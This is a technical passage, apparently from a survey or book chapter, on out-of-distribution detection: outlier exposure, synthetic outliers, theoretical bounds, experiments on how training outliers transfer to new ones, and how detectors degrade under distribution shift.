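The quantity $r$ has the same form as the outlier probability given earlier, but with auxiliary outliers in place of real ones. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues show in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that many methods estimate $r$ or a quantity computed from it. A two-class network trained to separate normal data from auxiliary outliers learns $1-r$. The ratio of two density models ranks inputs in the same order as $1-r$, as does the ideal solution of a training method that lowers energy on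 normal data and raises it on outliers.

Both recipes still use ERM, now on a mixture of normal data and auxiliary outliers, so the support argument still applies. Where both densities are zero, $r$ is undefined (0/0) and the loss does not constrain the output. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to use auxiliary outliers whose support covers the entire input space.

### When the two recipes disagree

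A network with an extra class gives two scores: $1-r$, the probability that the input is normal, and the highest probability among the known classes. The second score depends on both $r$ and how clearly the input belongs to one of the known classes, as does the ideal confidence under outlier exposure. A low value of any of these three scores suggests an outlier. The table compares them for a ten-class problem, with invented values of $r$ and of the highest true class probability.

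| Input | $r$ | Highest $p_k$ | $1-r$ | Highest known class | OE confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal but ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Outlier resembling the auxiliary ones and one known class | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Outlier unlike the auxiliary ones | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the real outliers follow the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, $1-r$ is the best possible score, and the other two scores can rank an ambiguous normal input below an outlier. If the real outliers follow a different distribution, $1-r$ may be useless, but uncertainty about the class can still help detect some of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown, although the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

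They also describe a case in which outlier exposure must fail. In it, a network identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so with 20 countries the correct output for a photograph of that side is 0.05 for each. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to output 0.05 for each country on those as well. The outputs for the coin and the chip are then the same, even though the two look quite different. A network with an extra "none of these" class gives that class a probability near 0 for the coin and near 1 for the chip. The case illustrates an objection by Li and colleagues that a network trained with outlier exposure still has only the known classes to choose from.

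Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, criticise uniform labels for a different reason. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and uniform labels push the network to ignore this resemblance. They replace the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, so that "truck" keeps a somewhat higher probability. In the ideal solution, the softened target would give the school bus a higher confidence than uniform labels do, so any advantage must come from how real networks learn and generalise.

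### Outliers on one side only

A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the auxiliary outliers differ from the outliers encountered in use. Normal data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The auxiliary outliers have mean 4 and the outliers encountered in use have mean −4, both with standard deviation 1. A supervised detector learns to separate normal data from the auxiliary outliers, with the two classes weighted equally.

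The ratio of the two training densities is $e^{4x-8}$, so the ideal outlier probability is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{8-4x}}$$

The outlier probability $r$ passes 0.5 at $x=2$, so the detector flags every input above that point. Its AUROC is 0.998 on auxiliary outliers but 0.002 on the outliers met in use, because $r$ keeps falling as $x$ decreases. An input at −4 gets an outlier probability of about $4\times10^{-11}$, compared with 0.0003 for the most typical normal input, at 0. A detector that ignored the auxiliary outliers and flagged inputs far from 0 would have had an AUROC of 0.995 on either kind.

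Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, describe a medical version of this problem. If all the known sick patients have high blood pressure, the detector classifies a patient with very low blood pressure as normal, because such a reading is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the known sick ones. To fix this, they add synthetic outliers to the training data, spread uniformly over the input space.

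The next table applies this remedy to the Gaussian example, with the uniform outliers drawn from between −10 and 10. In the last row, half the outliers are auxiliary ones around 4 and half are uniform. The total weight on outliers is the same in all three rows.

| Outliers in training | Inputs flagged | Normal inputs flagged | Outliers around 4 caught | Outliers around −4 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
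| Around 4 | Above 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | About 0% |
| Uniform | Below −2.04 or above 2.04 | 4.2% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Half of each | Below −2.35 or above 2.01 | 3.1% | 97.7% | 95.0% |

The uniform outliers make the detector useful on both sides but also cause more false alarms. The training data still has no outliers below −10 or above 10. The ideal detector would accept an input at 15, because the density of normal data there is tiny but above zero, while the density of training outliers is zero. A real network's output at 15 depends on its inductive bias.

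Inductive bias matters at −4 as well. Among 10,000 normal training examples, only 0.3 on average fall below −4, so the data barely constrain a flexible network there. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020) uses a detector whose probability of "normal" is $e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}$, where $\phi(x)$ is the network's feature vector. It accepts only inputs whose features fall inside a ball. In the Gaussian example, if $\phi(x)$ is a multiple of $x$, scaled so that the outlier probability is 0.5 at $x=2$, then the outlier probability at −4 is 0.94, even though the auxiliary outliers are all on the other side. The detector flags −4 because its design builds in the assumption that outliers surround the normal data, which the training examples do not show.

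### Covering a space with many dimensions

Uniform outliers work in one dimension because a few of them can fill the interval. About 20 points spaced one unit apart cover a length of 20. Covering $d$ such dimensions at that spacing takes about $20^d$ points, which is about $10^{3997}$ for the 3,072 values of a small colour image.

Theoretical results for neural networks have the same dependence on dimension. Lau and colleagues prove that the error of a network trained on normal data, known anomalies and uniform outliers approaches the lowest possible error as all three samples grow. In one typical case, ignoring a logarithmic factor, their bound on the gap between the two errors shrinks as $n^{-2/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest sample and $d$ is the dimension of the data. Halving the bound takes four times as much data in one dimension, about 90 times as much in ten, and about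 $3\times10^{15}$ times as much in a hundred.

Random images are also too easy to recognise. When every pixel value is random, neighbouring values differ by about a third of the full range on average, far more than in most photographs. A network can separate photographs from such noise almost perfectly by checking how smooth an image is, and will then accept a smooth photograph of anything. Similarly, when Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of real images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

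Even unlimited noise would only reproduce the density methods discussed earlier, because Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal detector trained against uniform noise ranks inputs exactly as the density of normal data does. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) uses this equivalence in practice. This helps because developers can measure a classifier's error, but they cannot directly measure from data how accurately they have found the region where normal data are dense.

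Learned features can reduce the number of dimensions that training outliers need to cover. Suppose that the features of natural photographs vary mainly in five directions. Dividing each direction into twenty steps gives 3.2 million combinations, and a large photo collection might include examples of most of them. A picture of a lamp used as a training outlier can then help the classifier flag a kettle, even if no kettle appears in training, provided the two have similar metallic surfaces and curved outlines. This is the usual argument for using varied real photographs instead of noise as auxiliary outliers. The argument fails for a new class whose features the network maps onto those of a known class.

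Ruff and colleagues needed only 64 random real photographs as training outliers to outperform earlier detectors in a test with a single normal class. They attribute this to the photographs having detail at several scales, so that each one supplies many examples of what normal images do not contain. Blurring the outliers, which removes the fine detail, quickly made the detector worse.

### A bound based on distance

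How badly training on auxiliary outliers can go wrong depends on how far the real outliers are from the auxiliary ones. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measures this gap with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. For the Gaussians with means 4 and −4, every grain moves 8 units, so $W=8$.

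The bound applies to the classifier $\hat f$ that minimises the outlier exposure loss on the training examples. Under certain assumptions, it holds with high probability that

$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat f) + w R_{\text{out}}(\hat f) \le \min_f\big[R_{\text{in}}(f) + w R_{\text{aux}}(f)\big] + w L\,W(P_{\text{out}}, P_{\text{aux}}) + \varepsilon$$

The three risks $R$ are the expected losses on normal data, real outliers and auxiliary outliers. $L$ limits how fast the loss on outliers can change as the input changes, and $\varepsilon$ is a sampling error that shrinks as developers collect more normal data and more auxiliary outliers. The distance term comes from pairing each real outlier with an auxiliary one, as in moving the sand. The losses within a pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs, so the average losses differ by at most $L$ times $W$. Collecting more normal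 data or more auxiliary outliers does not change this term.

In the Gaussian example, the detector's loss on an outlier is $-\log r(x)$, whose slope is never steeper than 4. The loss averages about 0.06 on the auxiliary outliers, so it can average at most $0.06 + 4\times8$, or about 32, on outliers at a distance of 8 from them. On the outliers around −4, which are at that distance, the actual average is 24.

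The bound does not imply that outliers farther from the auxiliary ones are always harder to detect. Outliers around 12 are also at a distance of 8 from the auxiliary ones, but the detector flags practically all of them because they are farther out on the same side. Developers also cannot use the bound to predict how well their own detector will do, because they would need to know the distribution of the real outliers to calculate $W$.

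Wang and colleagues use the bound to design a training method. Instead of training on the auxiliary outliers alone, they train against the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of them, which reduces the distance term to $wL\max(W-\rho, 0)$. Searching through all such distributions is infeasible, so the method searches for difficult features instead:

1. It computes the features of each auxiliary outlier in a batch and adds a little random noise.
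2. It moves the features, in ten small steps, in the direction that most increases the outlier loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved.
3. It adjusts the penalty to keep the average movement near $\rho$, then trains the network on the moved features.

A larger $\rho$ covers more possible outliers but makes the training task harder. In the Gaussian example, the distributions within a distance of 4 of the auxiliary outliers include the normal data, so a detector trained with $\rho=4$ would have to both accept and flag the same inputs. $\rho$ would have to be 8 to bring the distance term to zero for the outliers around −4. Wang and colleagues choose $\rho$ using held-out normal data and auxiliary outliers, and report better detection than with ordinary outlier exposure.

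### Making outliers from normal data

In some fields, such as medicine, suitable auxiliary outliers are scarce or expensive. Synthetic-outlier methods create them from the normal data, usually as feature vectors, because generating whole images takes much more computation. The aim is to place the synthetic outliers where real ones are likely to be, which would make $W$ in the bound small. Since nobody has seen the real outliers, each method has to assume where they are.

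Virtual Outlier Synthesis (2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples from its low-density edges. The network then learns to give these samples a higher energy than normal features. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that real outliers need not follow such a simple distribution. They instead place outliers along directions in which the features of a class hardly vary. Each outlier must be far enough from the class mean to be distinguishable from normal data, but close enough to be a useful training example.

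Each outlier's Mahalanobis distance must lie between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances of held-out normal inputs. If a class had ten features with a Gaussian distribution, the outliers would lie 4.3 to 4.8 standard deviations from the mean. That is a distance of only 0.86 to 0.96 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.2, but about 13 to 14 in a direction where it is 3.

Outliers close to the known classes may all be similar, so Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate outliers in a chain, each starting from the last. The chain begins halfway between two neighbouring classes and tends to move towards points farther from the training features of both. A check rejects points that are too likely to belong to any known class. The resulting outliers range from nearly normal to very unusual.

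All these methods can move the boundary of the accepted region in feature space. But a synthetic feature vector isn't computed from an image, so it can't train the earlier layers to detect the visual details that distinguish a new class. If the network gives dogs similar features to cats, as the one trained by Li and colleagues did, the detector couldn't distinguish a synthetic outlier with those features from a cat, and these methods are designed to avoid generating such outliers.

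## Experiments on how far training outliers carry over to new ones

Inductive bias affects how a network trained on auxiliary outliers treats inputs unlike its training data, and researchers have to investigate this bias by experiment. They usually train the network with one collection of outliers and test it on others that it has never seen.

### The 2018 results for outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers for five image datasets and three text datasets and briefly fine-tuned each one with outlier exposure. For auxiliary outliers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, for small images; ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, for larger images; and sentences from Wikipedia for text. They removed any auxiliary image that also appeared in the test data, and chose their settings using noise and distorted normal images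 instead of the test outliers.

The table gives AUROC before and after fine-tuning for some of the image tests. False alarms are the share of normal images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers.

| Normal data | New outliers | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Icons and emojis | 0.96 → 1.00 | 11% → 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.92 → 0.98 | 29% → 5% |
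| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 44% → 28% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 65% → 62% |
| TinyImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 0.73 → 0.98 | 67% → 12% |
| 365 kinds of scene | Textures | 0.67 → 0.91 | 84% → 50% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.62 → 0.63 | 87% → 88% |

The average false alarm rate over all the outliers tested fell from 35% to 10% for CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 39% for CIFAR-100. Detection also improved on text, where the average AUROC for a classifier of film reviews rose from 0.62 to 0.89.

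Some of these outliers looked nothing like the auxiliary ones. The house-number classifier's auxiliary outliers were photographs of ordinary scenes and objects, yet it became almost perfect at flagging emojis. Outlier exposure also helped a generative model of CIFAR-10 that gave house numbers too high a density, the fault described earlier. Its AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.16 to 0.76.

Both failures in the table involve near outliers and many normal classes. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, so a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck shares most of its features with a normal class. A new kind of scene probably resembles at least one of the 365 known kinds. The auxiliary collections, though broad, helped very little in either case.

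The successes also call for some caution, because removing duplicate images does not remove similar ones. The TinyImageNet classifier had to flag images from 800 other ImageNet classes after training on auxiliary outliers from thousands of further classes in the same source, so many of the test outliers probably closely resembled ones it had trained on.

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive material. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-100 instead when part of CIFAR-10 was the normal data. Their average AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.961 in earlier work using the original collection, so the result does not depend on millions of images.

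### Keyboards, porcupines and an outlier class

Li and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, with very few kinds of outlier. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the outlier class, but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice.

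Resemblance was measured by comparing the embeddings of class names from BERT, a language model that represents words as vectors. Bottles and cans were close to the training outliers, while hamsters and mice were closer to the normal classes. The training data suggest a simple explanation. They contained no animals except porcupines, so any feature that identifies animals was enough to recognise a porcupine. A hamster has such features but none of the features of a cup or a skyscraper.

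Similarity between names is a crude measure of similarity between pictures. In CIFAR-100 a mouse is an animal, but the word may also be close to "keyboard" in BERT's embeddings because it also names a computer accessory. The experiment used only two normal classes and two outlier classes, so it provides little evidence about how well a broad collection of training outliers would work. It does show that a classifier doesn't learn to treat an extra class as "anything else" just because the developers gave it that name.

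### Relative scoring bias

A detector that misses some new outliers could still be better than one trained without any outliers. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, therefore compared pairs of detectors. One member of each pair trained only on normal data, and the other also trained on a single class of labelled anomalies. They gave each detector its own threshold, chosen to flag 5% of normal inputs, and measured recall, the share of anomalies it caught. The relative scoring bias is the difference:

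$$\xi = \text{recall with labelled anomalies} - \text{recall with normal data only}$$

A positive value means the labelled anomalies helped the detector find the test anomalies, and a negative value means they made it worse at finding them. Fixing the false alarm rate matters because a detector could otherwise raise its recall by flagging more inputs overall.

In one set of tests, the normal data were pictures of T-shirts and similar tops from Fashion-MNIST. The baseline was Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal inputs near a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of an anomaly. Its supervised counterpart, Deep SAD, also pushes labelled anomalies away from the point. The table gives recall for each type of clothing, with asterisks marking the types used in training.

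| Anomaly | Normal data only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71%* | 11% | 69%* |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100%* | 100%* |

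Training with shirts produced a relative scoring bias of +77 points on pullovers and −63 on boots. The baseline caught nearly all the boots, which look nothing like tops, but the detector trained with shirts missed most of them. Training with sneakers improved recall for footwear and bags but barely changed it for the other types.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the labelled anomalies are to normal data. Learning to flag shirts, which are hard to distinguish from tops, changes the detector's scores a great deal and affects other anomalies unevenly. Sneakers are easy to distinguish from tops, so learning to flag them requires a smaller change.

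The pattern was starker in recordings of mobile-phone radio spectrum, where the anomalies were two kinds of narrowband attack, which resembled normal use, and two kinds of wideband attack, which did not. The baseline caught 99% of the wideband attacks and almost none of the narrowband ones. After training with one kind of narrowband attack, the detector caught 99% of that kind and 93% of the other narrowband kind, but its recall on the two wideband kinds fell to 38% and 50%. When the researchers trained with a wideband attack instead, recall on wideband attacks stayed near 100%, but the detector still caught only 6% and 3% of the narrowband attacks.

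The harm done by labelled anomalies also depends on the detector. Ye and colleagues also tested autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct normal inputs and flag inputs they reconstruct badly. Training with shirts as the labelled anomalies lowered an autoencoder's recall only from 98% to 90% on boots, but from 59% to 7% on trousers.

Developers can estimate the relative scoring bias only if they have labelled examples of the unknown anomalies that will occur in use, and more examples of known anomalies would not help. If a tenth of the validation examples are anomalies, Ye and colleagues' guarantee requires at least 5 million examples to estimate the bias to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This bound is loose, since in their simulations the estimate had largely settled with 10,000.

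### Blue digits

Liznerski and colleagues separated two kinds of resemblance in an experiment with handwritten digits in seven colours. An image counted as normal if the digit was red or if it was a one in any colour, so a green seven was an anomaly. They trained one classifier to tell normal images from handwritten letters coloured in the same way, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the anomalies. They trained another on real anomalies, but only blue ones, and it reached 0.75.

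The letters were better training outliers than the blue anomalies, even though a blue eight has the same shape as a yellow eight and is an anomaly by the same definition. Because the letters came in many colours, no rule about a single colour could separate them from normal images. The blue anomalies allowed a narrower rule, "blue and not a one", which fits all the training data but fails to flag a yellow eight.

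The second classifier learned somewhat more than this rule. Blue digits make up a sixth of the anomalies, so a detector that ranked them perfectly and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of $\tfrac16 + \tfrac56 \times 0.5$, or 0.58.

To see what each classifier had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to alter an anomaly as little as possible until the classifier accepted it as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator turned anomalies red or changed them into ones, which fits the definition of normal. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, the generator made sensible changes only to a blue digit. Its altered versions of a cyan five and a yellow eight did not look normal to a person.

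### Variety and nearness to normal data

The blue digits lacked variety, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already measured how the variety of training outliers affects detection. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most outliers with few false alarms. Guessing would have scored about 17% in their tests. The average score was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding further classes barely helped.

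The number of images mattered much less. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images made a negligible difference, and Ruff and colleagues' detector needed just 64 random photographs when there was a single normal class. The variety needed probably depends on how varied the normal data are. Using CIFAR-10 as auxiliary outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's outlier detection, since ten kinds of outlier had to define the boundary around a hundred normal classes.

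A narrow definition of normal may also explain why training outliers sometimes help detect surprisingly different anomalies. In another of Liznerski and colleagues' tests, the normal data were certain kinds of German traffic sign, such as speed limits, and the anomalies were other signs. The auxiliary outliers were photographs from CIFAR-100, which has no class for traffic signs. The average AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.58 for Deep SVDD trained without outliers.

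Training outliers also help more when they resemble the normal data, because a network can separate obviously different ones, such as random noise, without learning anything more general. If only the auxiliary sentences contained capital letters, for example, the network could separate them by capitalisation alone. Hendrycks and colleagues found that processing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal text improved detection significantly.

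Too much emphasis on difficult outliers, however, can make a detector worse at finding other anomalies. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest auxiliary outliers more weight, the detector got better at the hardest anomalies and slightly worse at noise. This is a mild form of the drop in recall on boots in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Nearness was harmful there because shirts were the only labelled anomalies. When half of the labelled anomalies were sneakers instead, recall on boots recovered from 29% to 95% and recall on pullovers stayed at 90%. Only recall on trousers, which were not much like shirts or sneakers, remained well below the baseline.

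Training on a broad set of outliers does not guarantee better detection of every distant outlier either. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, described earlier, was trained with outlier exposure on images from 597 other classes but got no better at detecting handwritten digits. They attribute this to the difference between digits and natural photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier did get better at detecting photographs of house numbers, so the problem is not digits themselves. Those photographs have natural colours and textures, which handwritten digits on a plain background lack.

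### Synthetic objects in street scenes

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a classifier trained alongside an image generator, whose artificial pictures served as outliers. On CIFAR-10, its false alarm rate was 37%, compared with 32% for an ordinary classifier. Fine-tuning the same network with real photographs as outliers reduced the rate to 12%.

Image generators have since improved, and researchers now have several ways to make or select auxiliary outliers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that search a collection for outliers near the boundary of the normal data, blend outliers with normal images, alter outliers to make them more informative, or generate realistic new ones.

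Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, applied generated outliers to driving, which Li and colleagues had named as a case where the outliers differ every time. Their system has to locate each object in a photograph as well as classify it. An ordinary object detector treats unfamiliar objects as background and may report nothing at all. The researchers made their training data in four steps:

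1. A chatbot listed 90 kinds of object that would be unusual in a street, including animals and household items.
2. An image generator painted these objects into real street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a known object such as a car.
3. A second model checked each result and drew an accurate box around the new object. If the generator had painted another car instead of a penguin, the researchers restored the original image.
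4. They fine-tuned an object detector on the altered photographs with one extra class for outliers.

They tested it on real photographs of unusual objects and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects, placing boxes accurately and avoiding false alarms. On a set of road obstacles, the score rose from 12.0 without synthetic outliers to 48.7 with them.

Of the 90 kinds of object, 20 also occurred in the test photographs. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 from training to check whether the detector needed to have seen them. The score on road obstacles fell only from 48.7 to 47.2. Removing 20 kinds that did not occur in the tests instead lowered it to 48.3, so about 1 point of a gain of nearly 37 depended on training with objects that occurred in the tests. With a different detector and another test set of lost cargo and other road hazards, variety mattered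 at least as much as an exact match, since removing the 20 kinds that occurred in the tests lowered the score from 29.2 to 25.6 and removing 20 others lowered it to 25.1.

This is good evidence for transfer to unseen kinds of object, with two qualifications. The 70 kinds left in training still included animals and household items, so a removed kind may have closely resembled one that remained. The detectors had also been pretrained on large collections of everyday photographs, so they had already seen some of the "new" kinds of object.

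Other kinds of resemblance to the training data mattered more than the type of object. The detector found 85% of the objects in the road obstacle set, which has the same forward-facing view as the training photographs, but only 57% in a set of web photographs with different viewpoints and sometimes whole flocks of sheep. An ordinary detector that reported anything it noticed as an outlier found 61% of the objects in the web set, but with over five times as many false alarms. Adding training scenes from the same country and camera system as the lost-cargo photographs raised the score on those photographs by 3 to 4 points for two of three detectors and did not help the third.

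Ilyas and colleagues also compared their method with Virtual Outlier Synthesis, which generates outliers as feature vectors. Virtual Outlier Synthesis found only 3% of the road obstacles, partly because it evaluates only the boxes that the underlying detector proposes, and that detector had learned to treat unfamiliar objects as background.

### Time series with mismatched outliers

In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) trained and tested on different kinds of outliers. They used 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings, sound and body movement. Each dataset served in turn as the normal data, with the others as outliers. Near outliers came from the same type of signal as the normal data, and far outliers came from other types. The researchers trained with far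 outliers and tested on near ones, and also did the reverse.

On signals with several channels, training with far outliers lowered the FPR95 on near ones from 6.1% to 4.9%, but training with near outliers raised the FPR95 on far ones from 3.3% to 4.2%. The increase came from the less common types of far outlier, which the researchers grouped together. Their FPR95 rose from 1.3% to 5.6%, while that of the five most common types fell slightly.

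The near outliers were fewer and less varied, which Lunardi and colleagues consider a realistic limitation. Blending them with normal data to add variety lowered the FPR95 on far outliers to 3.0%, slightly better than without any auxiliary outliers. These effects are small because the detector was already good. It used distances between features, and the auxiliary outliers were used only to shape those features.

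Ordinary outlier exposure with softmax confidence did much worse. Its FPR95 on near outliers was 76%, compared with 63% for the softmax confidence of a classifier trained without outliers. The result with mismatched outliers therefore depends on how the network uses them as well as on how varied they are.

### The space in which resemblance matters

Li and colleagues concluded that training outliers must closely resemble later ones. This fits the results for keyboards and porcupines, but not those for emojis, traffic signs or road obstacles, unless "resemble" has a particular meaning. It cannot mean similarity between pixels, because dresses and bags in Ye and colleagues' data are equally far from shirts pixel by pixel, yet training with shirts helped to detect dresses and made bags harder to detect. Belonging to the same category is not enough either, as the experiment with blue digits showed.

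A method that Shen and colleagues propose offers a more useful way to think about resemblance. It learns two sets of directions in feature space, one that captures how normal data vary and another that captures how auxiliary outliers vary. For each input, it computes how much of the feature vector $z$ lies outside each set:

$$E_{\text{in}} = \|z - U_{\text{in}}U_{\text{in}}^\top z\|^2, \qquad E_{\text{aux}} = \|z - U_{\text{aux}}U_{\text{aux}}^\top z\|^2$$

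The columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{aux}}$ are the two sets of directions. The score is $E_{\text{aux}} - E_{\text{in}}$, and a low score suggests an outlier. (The full method also centres the features and scales them to the same length.)

The next table applies the score to four invented inputs whose feature vectors have length 1.

| Input | $E_{\text{in}}$ | $E_{\text{aux}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
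| Normal | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Outlier with features of the auxiliary ones | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Outlier with features of neither | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Outlier with features of a normal class | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A threshold of 0.6 would flag the second and third inputs and accept the fourth. An outlier therefore does not have to resemble the auxiliary outliers to be flagged, if it clearly lacks the features of normal data. The fourth input is comparable to a hamster shown to the network whose only classes were porcupines and keyboards, or an unfamiliar scene shown to the classifier of 365 kinds of scene.

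Auxiliary outliers help a network detect a new outlier when the features that separate them from normal data also separate the new one. In the trained network's features, the new outlier has to be more like the auxiliary outliers than like the normal data. Using varied auxiliary outliers helps because it rules out features that identify only one kind of outlier, such as the colour blue. Outliers near the normal data also help, because the network has to learn finer differences to separate them, provided that they lie close to the normal data on many sides.

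This rule is an inference, since none of these experiments measured resemblance in the trained network's features and compared it with detection. The closest evidence comes from a study of corruptions, in which Mintun and colleagues found that distance in feature space predicted error fairly well for 12 of 15 corruption types. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because training on the outliers changes the features.

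Developers can instead repeat Ilyas and colleagues' check by leaving some kinds of outlier out of training and measuring how many outliers of those kinds the detector still catches. Leaving out a whole group, such as all animals, is a stricter test than leaving out a single kind, because the detector then has to flag a sheep without having trained on a dog.

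## Why supervised detectors degrade when deployment data change

Developers can test a supervised detector on kinds of outlier left out of its training, but that test happens at one moment, and the detector's inputs keep changing after release. The false alarm rate and recall they measure apply to later inputs only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the test data.

### Three changes and their effects

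Normal inputs can drift. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a worn sensor mounting that vibrates more, heavier rain than the designers planned for, and training data that lack situations too dangerous or expensive to record. The kinds of outlier can change, for example when a company releases a new image generator and people start posting fakes made with it. The share of outliers can also change, as it does during a wave of attacks.

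Suppose a detector gives each input a score and flags scores above a threshold. Scores for normal inputs have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 1.645 wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. Outliers make up 10% of all inputs, and their scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers.

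| Change | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 67% |
| Mean normal score rises from 0 to 1 | 26% | 91% | 28% |
| Mean outlier score falls from 3 to 1 | 5% | 26% | 37% |
| Share of outliers falls from 10% to 1% | 5% | 91% | 16% |

With 10,000 inputs a day, the drift in normal scores raises false alarms from 450 to about 2,300. Raising the threshold to 2.645 would bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, but recall would fall to 64%. If a fault had raised the outliers' scores by 1 as well, the new threshold would restore both the false-alarm rate and recall.

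Staff who check flagged inputs will soon notice extra false alarms, but a fall in recall is harder to notice because nobody normally checks the inputs the detector accepts.

A change in the share of outliers affects only precision, as long as the scores of each group stay the same. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *TESSERACT* with Android malware detectors. They raised the share of malware in the test data by removing harmless apps, and precision rose while recall stayed about the same. For one detector trained on data with 90% malware, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.39 on test data with 10% malware and 0.80 on test data with 90%. Most estimates they cite put the real share of malware among Android apps at 6–10%, so the higher score would have been misleading.

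Network intrusion detection is a more extreme case because nearly all traffic is harmless. If one connection in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with 91% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 550 false alarms for each attack it catches. Kan and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy.

### A bound on the error after a shift

How much worse a detector can get depends partly on how far the new data are from the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for any classifier $h$ that chooses between two labels, such as "normal" and "outlier":

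$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \le R_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac12\, d(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}) + \lambda$$

Here $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ are the error rates on the old and new data. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of these two error rates that any single available classifier can achieve. Any two classifiers disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of available classifiers.

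The proof uses the best joint classifier $h^*$, the one that reaches $\lambda$.

1. If $h$ is wrong on a new input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of $h$ on new data is therefore at most the error of $h^*$ there plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of $d$, their disagreement on new data exceeds their disagreement on old data by at most $\tfrac12 d$.
3. When they disagree on an old input, one of them is wrong. Their disagreement on old data is therefore at most the sum of their old errors.
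4. Adding these up gives the old error of $h$, plus $\tfrac12 d$, plus both errors of $h^*$, which sum to $\lambda$.

For the drift in normal scores from 0 to 1, suppose the available classifiers are all possible thresholds. The old error is 5.4%. Scores below 0.5 make up 69% of normal inputs before the drift and 31% after it. With outliers making up 10% of all inputs, this gives a distance term of 34.5 points. The best joint threshold is about 2.8, which gives a $\lambda$ of 11.9%. These terms add up to a bound of about 52%, compared with an actual error of 24% after the drift.

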